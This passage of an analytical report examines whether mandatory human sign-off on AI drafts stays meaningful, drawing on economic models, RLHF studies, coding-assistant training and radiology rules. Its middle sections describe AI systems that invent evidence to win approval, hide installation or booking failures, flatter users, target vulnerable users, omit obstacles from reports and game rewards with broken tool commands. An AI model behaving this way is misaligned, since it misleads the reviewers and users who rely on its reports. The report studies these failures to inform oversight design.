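Whether that outcome is bad depends on who bears the loss. If each error does only $500 of harm, the reviewer is right to stop checking. Over 1,000 drafts, the 2% system costs $5,000 in checking and $3,000 for the six missed errors, while the unchecked 1% system costs only $5,000 in errors. But suppose each error also costs a patient or client $4,500. The total is then $35,000 for the 2% system with checking and $50,000 for the 1% system without it. Checking a draft from the 1% system would prevent an average of $35 in losses, only $3.50 of which would fall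 on the reviewer. Requiring sign-off does not close that gap unless it also changes how much the reviewer loses when an error gets through.

Outputs built to be approved can also discourage checking altogether. If the error rate stays at 2% but the errors become harder to see, so that a check catches only 40% of them, the benefit of checking falls to $4 and the reviewer stops checking. All 20 errors go through, including those a check would have caught, even though the system is as accurate as before.

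*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives the same kind of sudden switch in a model of workers who use AI. In one version, workers keep up full effort until the AI's reliability reaches (β − γ)/β, where β is what a unit of effort produces and γ is its cost. Effort then drops abruptly, and productivity falls with it. If γ is a fifth of β, this happens at 80% reliability. The change would probably look more gradual among real reviewers, because they differ in time, skill and exposure to loss, and many won't know the system's error rate.

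### When a weaker AI gives better results

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) works out when an organisation might do better with a worse AI because a better one would make people work less. In the model, a person works to find out which option is best, and an AI finds the organisation's best option with some probability, which measures the AI's quality. The person works less as the AI gets better, because its suggestion is a decent fallback.

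In a simple version of the model where the person makes the final decision, the person's chance of finding a good option falls by one point for each point of AI quality. If the person's preferred option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as its ideal one, the organisation gets 0.80 without AI. With an AI of quality 0.4, the person succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise relies on the AI, so the organisation gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. With an AI of quality 0.9, it gets 0.89. The organisation does better with AI than without it only if the AI's quality is above 0.8.

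Athey, Bryan and Gans show that the organisation always prefers a better AI if people's effort responds little to the AI's quality, or if their interests differ so much from the organisation's that their effort is worth little. Otherwise it may prefer to weaken the AI deliberately. They call a weakened AI "unreliable" when it makes the final decision itself. When a person makes the final decision, as under a required sign-off, the equivalent is "antagonistic AI", which favours options the person dislikes so that the person works harder to avoid them. An output built to be approved does roughly the opposite, because it makes the suggestion comfortable to accept.

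Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications, judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured the candidates' ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had one of three AIs, which were right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI learned from the instructions how accurate it was, and they practised on the first 12 applications.

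The recruiters responded to the AI's quality much as the effort condition predicts. Those working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent slightly less time than those working alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI also followed it less often, in about 53% of cases compared with 74% for those with the 85% AI.

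The effect on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% AI raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the 75% AI by 3.1, but the difference between the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

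Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have beaten both groups if the recruiters had always accepted its advice. Their overrides lowered accuracy from 85% to about 74%. The recruiters with the better AI therefore followed it too little on this task, which doesn't fit the paper's title well. The instructions also described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers, so it is unclear which of these the recruiters were reacting to. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic that the difference in time and effort would remain. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people check a better AI less, but poor evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

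### Paying reviewers to keep checking

An employer could try to restore the incentive by paying for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct final outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate.

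For example, at a 2% error rate, a check by the reviewer with the $5 checking cost raises the chance of a correct final output by only 1.4 percentage points, so a bonus for each correct output must be at least $357 to make checking worthwhile. The bonus must be at least $714 at a 1% error rate and more than $7,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays it on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft is correct even without a check.

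Yin and colleagues also prove that no formula avoids the problem entirely if pay depends only on whether final outputs are correct, but the minimum they establish for such formulas grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that minimum by half rather than tenfold. Pay that depends on something else can avoid the problem. A $714 bonus for each genuine error caught would give the same incentive at a 1% error rate and cost about $5 per draft on average, though someone would have to confirm that each error was genuine. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them.

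According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, firms facing this cost may limit their use of advanced AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Where the law requires sign-off, a firm can't openly drop the check, but it can still do so in practice by keeping a reviewer in name only.

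Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that AI that fails in predictable places would be a cheaper solution. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 drafts, and nine of them fall in 100 drafts that the reviewer can identify. Checking one of those drafts is worth $31.50 to the reviewer, far more than the $5 it costs. Checking all 100 would catch about six of the ten errors, whereas a reviewer who couldn't tell the drafts apart would check none of them and miss every error. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a related conclusion from experimental data in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best arrangement they find automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people.

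A law that requires a signature on every output rules out the automated half of that arrangement, but a reviewer could still focus mostly on the uncertain cases, provided the supplier is candid about which those are. Agarwal and colleagues also find that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction looks confident, so a supplier that profits from approvals has a reason to make every draft look confident.

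## Language models trained on human ratings

The study by Wen and colleagues is the closest experimental test of whether training on people's ratings rewards approval over correctness. One group of people judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and the researchers had separate evidence of what was correct. But a later critique found faults in the training that change what the results mean.

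### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is true correctness, which everyone wants but which takes experts with unlimited time or a full set of tests to establish. The second is human judgement, the verdict of one person with limited time. The third is the training proxy, an automatic score that approximates human judgement and is used because training needs far more ratings than people can supply. RLHF raises this third score.

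One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers tried two proxies. One was a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' responses.

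The other task was programming, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, since people checking programs in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests each. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this crude proxy (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as they did with each other (0.63).

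The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific proxy | Reading, Chatbot Arena proxy | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
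| False approvals before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approvals after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. With the task-specific proxy, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

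Careless reviewing doesn't explain this. The readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Different questions don't explain it either, because the false approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. The programming result is statistically weaker, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

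When the researchers trained models on true correctness, correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals grew much less than under the proxies. This suggests that the imperfect proxies, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the increase in false approvals.

### What the models learned to do

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and evaluators found the later evidence more convincing. In an argument about the economics of open-access publishing, the RLHF-trained model invented figures for the gains to national economies, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

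Training changed the programs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators usually looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators easily found its fault because the code was clearly laid out.

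People therefore rejected the better of the two wrong programs. A reviewer who signs off on code after running three quick tests would make the same mistake. Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that had identified deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

### A critique of the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to build on the study and reran its code. As in the original, their model's score on the proxy rose while its accuracy fell. But the model had also learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they investigated why.

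The code cut every story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 86 to 88% of the questions. For most questions, the model in training could therefore only guess the answer and then argue for its guess.

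The reward model could not correct this because it was given none of the story. It scored a question, two answers and an argument, and could not distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. Wen's team replied that they limited its information by design, since human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions withholding the story from the reward model. However, an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. The table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, so few readers would have realized that the reward model lacked it.

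Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena proxy. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tested how much the missing text mattered by cutting it again while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the learning. But even with the text cut, the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the proxy rises while accuracy falls, was gone. That fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Their definition, like the strict reading of Laidlaw and colleagues'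 definition, also doesn't cover a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

The programming task has a milder version of the fault. The experiment's code cut short about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would explain the unreadable programs even if the model was under no pressure to fool people. They did not rerun this task.

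The critics also did not repeat the human study, so the rise in false approvals still measures how people responded to those particular models. The critique undermines the inference from those models to ordinary RLHF, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The critics accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they regard it as proven in practice where developers train on feedback from users.

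The repaired model gets 72% of its answers right, but nobody has measured how often a reader with three minutes would approve the 28% it gets wrong. Those errors might be harder to catch than an invented statistic, because the model can quote the real story.

### Who can see the evidence

The study and the critique suggest that the danger may depend on whether the system and the reviewer can examine the evidence. In the original training, the model was given a tenth of the story and the reward model none of it. The human readers had the full story, but only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary reading speed. Judgments therefore rested mostly on the argument. Once the model and the reward model had the full story, giving the right answer became a good way to get a high score.

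The original set-up was badly engineered, but some workplaces resemble it. A tool that drafts discharge notes may have no access to the X-ray report, and the doctor who signs them may have two minutes and a dozen other patients. A tool that summarises a one-page letter and shows the letter beside the summary is closer to the repaired version. If the hypothesis is right, selecting for approval should do much more harm in the first setting than in the second. No experiment has yet varied what reviewers can see while training models on their verdicts.

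Theory points the same way. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF mathematically for raters who see only part of what a system did. Such raters fill in the rest from their own beliefs, so training favours whatever looks best to them. If *G* is the true value of what the system did and *S* is the value a rater would infer from the visible part, the rater overestimates by max(0, *S* − *G*) and underestimates by max(0, *G* − *S*). Both errors can be averaged over everything the system does.

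In a failure called "deceptive inflation", a system gets better ratings than a comparison system, and raters overestimate it more. In a second failure, "overjustification", raters underestimate the system less, but it does worse work because it puts effort into showing its merits. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

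They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a top-rated system that isn't truly the best must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best system that isn't top-rated. The theorem doesn't give the size of the harm.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. In an illustration with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later. An assistant that reports errors openly then averages 2.5 points, and one that hides them averages 2.

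A rater who finds nothing in the log has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried, which scores 0. If the rater sees only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, silence scores −0.6. The assistant that hides errors then gets an average rating of (10 − 0.6)/2 = 4.7, against 2.5 for the open one, so training favors hiding errors. The open assistant would get the higher average only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

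A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. In another example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who assumes this means the assistant never tried pushes it to print long logs that nobody wants. A reviewer of legal drafts who distrusts short memos might get padded ones in the same way.

Lang and colleagues simulated four such cases, and ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them. Training that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three. In the fourth, the ratings contained too little information to determine which behaviour was best. This method also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see, which is much harder to specify in a hospital than in a toy problem.

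### Training on users' reactions

The reviewer who signs is in some ways more like a user than a paid rater. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so training rewards only tactics that work on the average rater. Users reveal things about themselves as they interact with a model, which could allow it to tailor its tactics to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated this possibility by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

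One scenario is a small version of the sign-off problem. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the failure. After training, it often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

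The researchers then had another model screen the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant began talking users out of booking instead, which the screening model was worse at recognising. Adding safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

In a simulated therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users prone to reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, but treated nearly everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity looked the same as before training. The equivalent for sign-off would be a drafting tool that learns which doctors check the doses. An average approval rate, or an audit of a few careful reviewers, would not reveal this.

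These users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the scenarios so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. They concede that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The results show that a model can find and exploit such weaknesses when they exist, but not how common they are among trained professionals.

The best-documented case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in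 check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. Before launch, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. Selection for approval therefore happened twice, once in training and once in the choice of which version to release.

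OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the case can't show how much the ratings contributed. The case also concerns tone and advice more than checkable errors, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often users approved something false. Still, it shows that a large developer can release a model that pleases people against their interests, despite having many safeguards. The fault was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, but an allergy omitted from a discharge note could go unnoticed for much longer.

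A newer finding concerns omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for its models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

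This is the same problem as the hidden installation error, but in models that people use for real work. A reviewer who reads a clean report has no reason to ask about an obstacle it doesn't mention. The cause is not established. The models may have learned to leave out obstacles because raters preferred clean reports. They might instead have learned to write shorter reports, or picked up the habit from automatically graded tasks in which no person rated anything. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the suspected reward and comparing how often they omit obstacles.

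### Raters are not signatories

Raters in these experiments had little to lose. A reader in Wen's study who approved a wrong answer forfeited $1.50, while a lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case may face sanctions. A reviewer with more at stake will probably demand stronger evidence before approving, and a professional who knows the patient or the case can notice things a stranger would miss. Both differences suggest that the experiments overstate how easily a signatory is persuaded.

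However, about half the answers in the reading task were wrong, so the evaluators had more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose last 200 drafts were fine.

The larger difference is that RLHF uses its ratings for training, while many signed decisions never reach a training set. They stay in a hospital's records or a law firm's files, often under duties of confidentiality, and the supplier may learn only whether the customer renewed the contract. In that case, the legal requirement for a signature does not itself train the model to produce outputs that people will sign.

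The signatory may still receive drafts from a model that learned elsewhere to please people. In Wen's study, a proxy built from the preferences of anonymous Chatbot Arena users produced arguments that misled different readers on a different task, but faults in the training make it uncertain how far this result would apply to a well-built system. If it does apply, the persuasiveness comes from general training and would exist without a sign-off law. The law would then matter because it puts a busy person's judgement between such a draft and its effects. The sign-off itself can shape the model only if the reviewer's decisions reach the supplier, as programmers' decisions to accept or ignore suggested code already do in some code-completion tools.

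## Coding assistants trained and judged on acceptance

The law rarely requires anyone to review computer code, but programming shows the full loop from approval back to training. Programmers accept or reject AI suggestions throughout the working day, the software records their decisions, and some suppliers train the next version of the model on those records. Most review rules come from employers, projects or industries. The payment-card industry's security standard, as reproduced by WithPCI, requires companies that review their own software by hand before release to use a reviewer other than the code's author and to get management's approval. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

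The evidence about training comes mostly from code completion, where a programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggested edit. For reviewers, most of the evidence concerns pull requests, which ask a project to merge changes into its shared code. No study has followed one product through training, review, and further training on the reviewers' decisions.

### How Cursor turned acceptance into a reward

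Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the model on users' decisions. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a version to users, recorded which suggestions they accepted, adjusted the model and repeated. Releasing each version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

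In the simplified version that the post describes, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for suggesting nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward makes a suggestion when it estimates that *p* is above that threshold. Cursor could set any other threshold *t* by making the reward 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Its actual reward also accounted for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

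The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. As a hypothetical example, if users accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Most of the higher acceptance rate therefore seems to come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which saves them time and need not involve any hidden errors.

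Cursor reports no measure of correctness other than acceptance, such as bugs or failed tests. It treats a low accept rate as a sign of too many incorrect suggestions. But the average reward depends only on *p*, the probability that users accept a suggestion. A wrong suggestion that users accept 60% of the time earns an average of 0.35, while a correct but unfamiliar one that they accept 30% of the time earns 0.05. How often such cases arise in training depends on how well users check suggestions. Many acceptances are probably informative about correctness, because a programmer halfway through a line often knows how it should end.

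### Which users' decisions favour hidden errors

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors in the suggestions shown to 55 students on a first-year programming course. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up might see a line that made it go down. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the planted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is expected, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too. The students' Tab acceptance rate barely correlated with the number of tests their finished programs passed (−0.10).

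A high accept rate can come from inattentive users as well as from good suggestions. Users who reject obvious mistakes but accept subtle ones, as many competent but busy people presumably do, train the model to hide its errors. A user who accepts everything does not have this effect, because under Cursor's simplified reward they give 0.75 to right and wrong suggestions alike, which encourages the model to suggest more without favouring either kind. A user who catches every error rewards only correct suggestions.

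In an experiment with 385 participants, reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*). Labelling a revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect. Complexity may partly explain why the tangled programs in Wen's RLHF experiment misled evaluators.

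### Suppliers' own accounts of what acceptance misses

Acceptance rate appeals to suppliers partly because it seems to track how customers feel. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier research in which the accept rate correlated strongly with programmers' perceived productivity. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could wrongly favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work.

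GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and it tests whether code containing the suggestions builds and runs correctly. It reports that its newer model has a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more retained characters. It also reports that the model outperformed a small OpenAI model on a standard test of filling gaps in code, so GitHub, unlike Cursor, gives some evidence of correctness.

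An early development version of GitHub's model learned to produce longer completions with too many comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs. GitHub called this reward hacking and added a penalty. It does not claim that the comments led to more acceptances, but they might have. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), an experiment with 173 programmers, found that comments significantly influenced how much AI-generated code people adopted, whatever their expertise. Although comments can help a reader find mistakes, they can also make wrong code look carefully thought out.

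Cursor later applied the same kind of training to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, and found two cases of reward hacking. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

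Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because they are trying to get something done and will object. This argument works well for failures users easily notice, such as useless commands or needless questions, but a security hole that nobody finds for a year earns the same reward as sound code. Cursor also measures how often edits stay in the codebase, and this measure rose by 2.28% in its test of the method. It improves on counting acceptances because it gives users time to discover faults, but edits with undiscovered faults stay in the codebase too.

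Training on acceptance data is spreading, though perhaps not to the reviews that most resemble a required sign-off. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual Copilot plans, including which outputs people accept or modify, unless the user opts out. Its Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, and their customers are probably the most likely to have formal rules about approving code.

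### Reviewers approve more as they gain experience

Reviewing a pull request is closer to a sign-off than pressing Tab is, because someone other than the author can decide whether the change goes in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers' decisions changed as they saw more AI-written code. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public GitHub projects. The reviews covered about seven months, ending in July 2025.

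| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers approved in 42.4% of reviews and only commented in the other 57.6%, which were not necessarily rejections. Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

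Approval of agent-written code rose while approval of human-written code fell, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of the time when the code came from an agent and 37.8% when it came from a person. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This comparison uses the same projects but doesn't match individual reviewers, so a change in who was reviewing could account for part of the change in rates.

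Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. They cite the 22% fall in inline comments, which was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rates had risen. But many comments are about faults, so better code would get fewer comments and more approvals even from a reviewer who read every line. The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time the pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

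The study's main limit is that it did not measure code quality, so the agents may have earned the extra trust. All the main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues reply that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for each reviewer. Experience could also have improved the code itself, because a person who both directs an agent and reviews its work may learn which tasks it handles well. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people involved in these reviews were often steering the agent instead of evaluating its work separately.

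Even if the reviewers became careless, they may have done so because faults became rarer and checking seemed less worthwhile, as the effort condition predicts. The study provides no evidence that a supplier trained or chose the agents for their success with these reviewers.

### Had the agents earned it?

Two studies used the same collection of pull requests to examine what happened after merging, and their results are mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later changes that repaired a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

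Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that the share of changes reversed within 90 days differed widely between suppliers. The rate was 11.5% for human-written changes, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan searched the history of each change's most heavily edited file for messages that suggested a reversal, so the counts may include reversals of other changes to that file.

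Codex had the lowest reversal rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents in Takerngsaksiri's, at 5.5%. A change can need repair without being bad enough to undo, so both results may be right, but together they don't establish how much reviewers should trust Codex. Neither study shows whether the code improved as Yu's reviewers gained experience. Both also leave out faults that nobody had found, the kind that selection for approval would favour.

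Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of AI code, compared with 19.4% for human code. These answers describe what people believe they do, whereas Yu's data record what a different group did. Reviewers could also start out strict with AI code and relax over time.

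Without a binding rule, the commonest outcome may be no review at all. Duma and colleagues found that most AI-written pull requests received none.

### Maintainers reject code that passes the tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a setting in which human reviewers were stricter than automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-generated pull requests for three established open-source projects. The AI systems wrote them for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automated tests on solutions to real software problems. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

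To allow for disagreement among maintainers, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, so a system with a 34% rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

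The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the original problem. The Decoder notes that many rejections were for functional errors. Human approval can therefore provide information that tests don't, because a test checks only the behaviour its author thought of, while a maintainer may know what else depends on the code.

The result doesn't establish how many faulty changes the maintainers accepted, because METR did not check the accepted changes further. The reviewing conditions were also unusually good. METR paid the maintainers by the hour and gave them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, whereas an ordinary reviewer may have a queue to clear. Each AI system had one attempt and could not respond to feedback. The newest dated from late 2025, so today's systems might do considerably better.

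Reviewers also reject some good pull requests. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from AI agents and concluded that merging or rejection alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance. Takerngsaksiri reports that only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests in that study showed a clear failure by the agent. A supplier that trained on these decisions would therefore penalise a lot of sound work along with the faulty code.

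The maintainers' judgement may also have been informative partly because nobody had trained the systems to satisfy them. If a supplier trained a system on maintainers' decisions, their approval could become less informative, like any other proxy. Detecting this would require a check not used in training, such as paying people to find faults in the approved code.

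## Radiologists signing reports drafted with AI

Radiologists interpret medical images and write the reports that other doctors use to choose a treatment. US hospital rules require a signature on these reports, whereas review of AI-written code is mostly left to employers. A radiologist's fee can also depend on the report. Some practices already use software to draft these reports, mostly as part of research.

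### Who signs, and who gets paid

Federal rules for hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, require the radiologist or other practitioner who performs a radiology service to sign the report of their interpretation. Medicare pays a doctor for interpreting a hospital scan only if there is a written report for the patient's record. The fee depends on the type of scan, not the time spent on it, so a radiologist who signs faster earns more per hour.

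When a trainee drafts a radiology report, Medicare already pays the supervising doctor only if they state that they personally reviewed the image and the trainee's interpretation, and that they agreed with the interpretation or edited it. A countersignature alone is not enough. An equivalent rule for AI drafts would bar radiologists from billing for text they approved without opening the scan. But it would rely on their own word, and a radiologist who looks at the scan and honestly agrees with a wrong draft would still get paid.

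In the EU, national law mostly governs signatures and payment. However, Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which covers X-rays, CT scans and other imaging with ionising radiation, requires a "practitioner" to take clinical responsibility for each exposure, including evaluating the result. The practitioner can be a doctor or another health professional whom national law allows to take that responsibility.

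### From image to signed text

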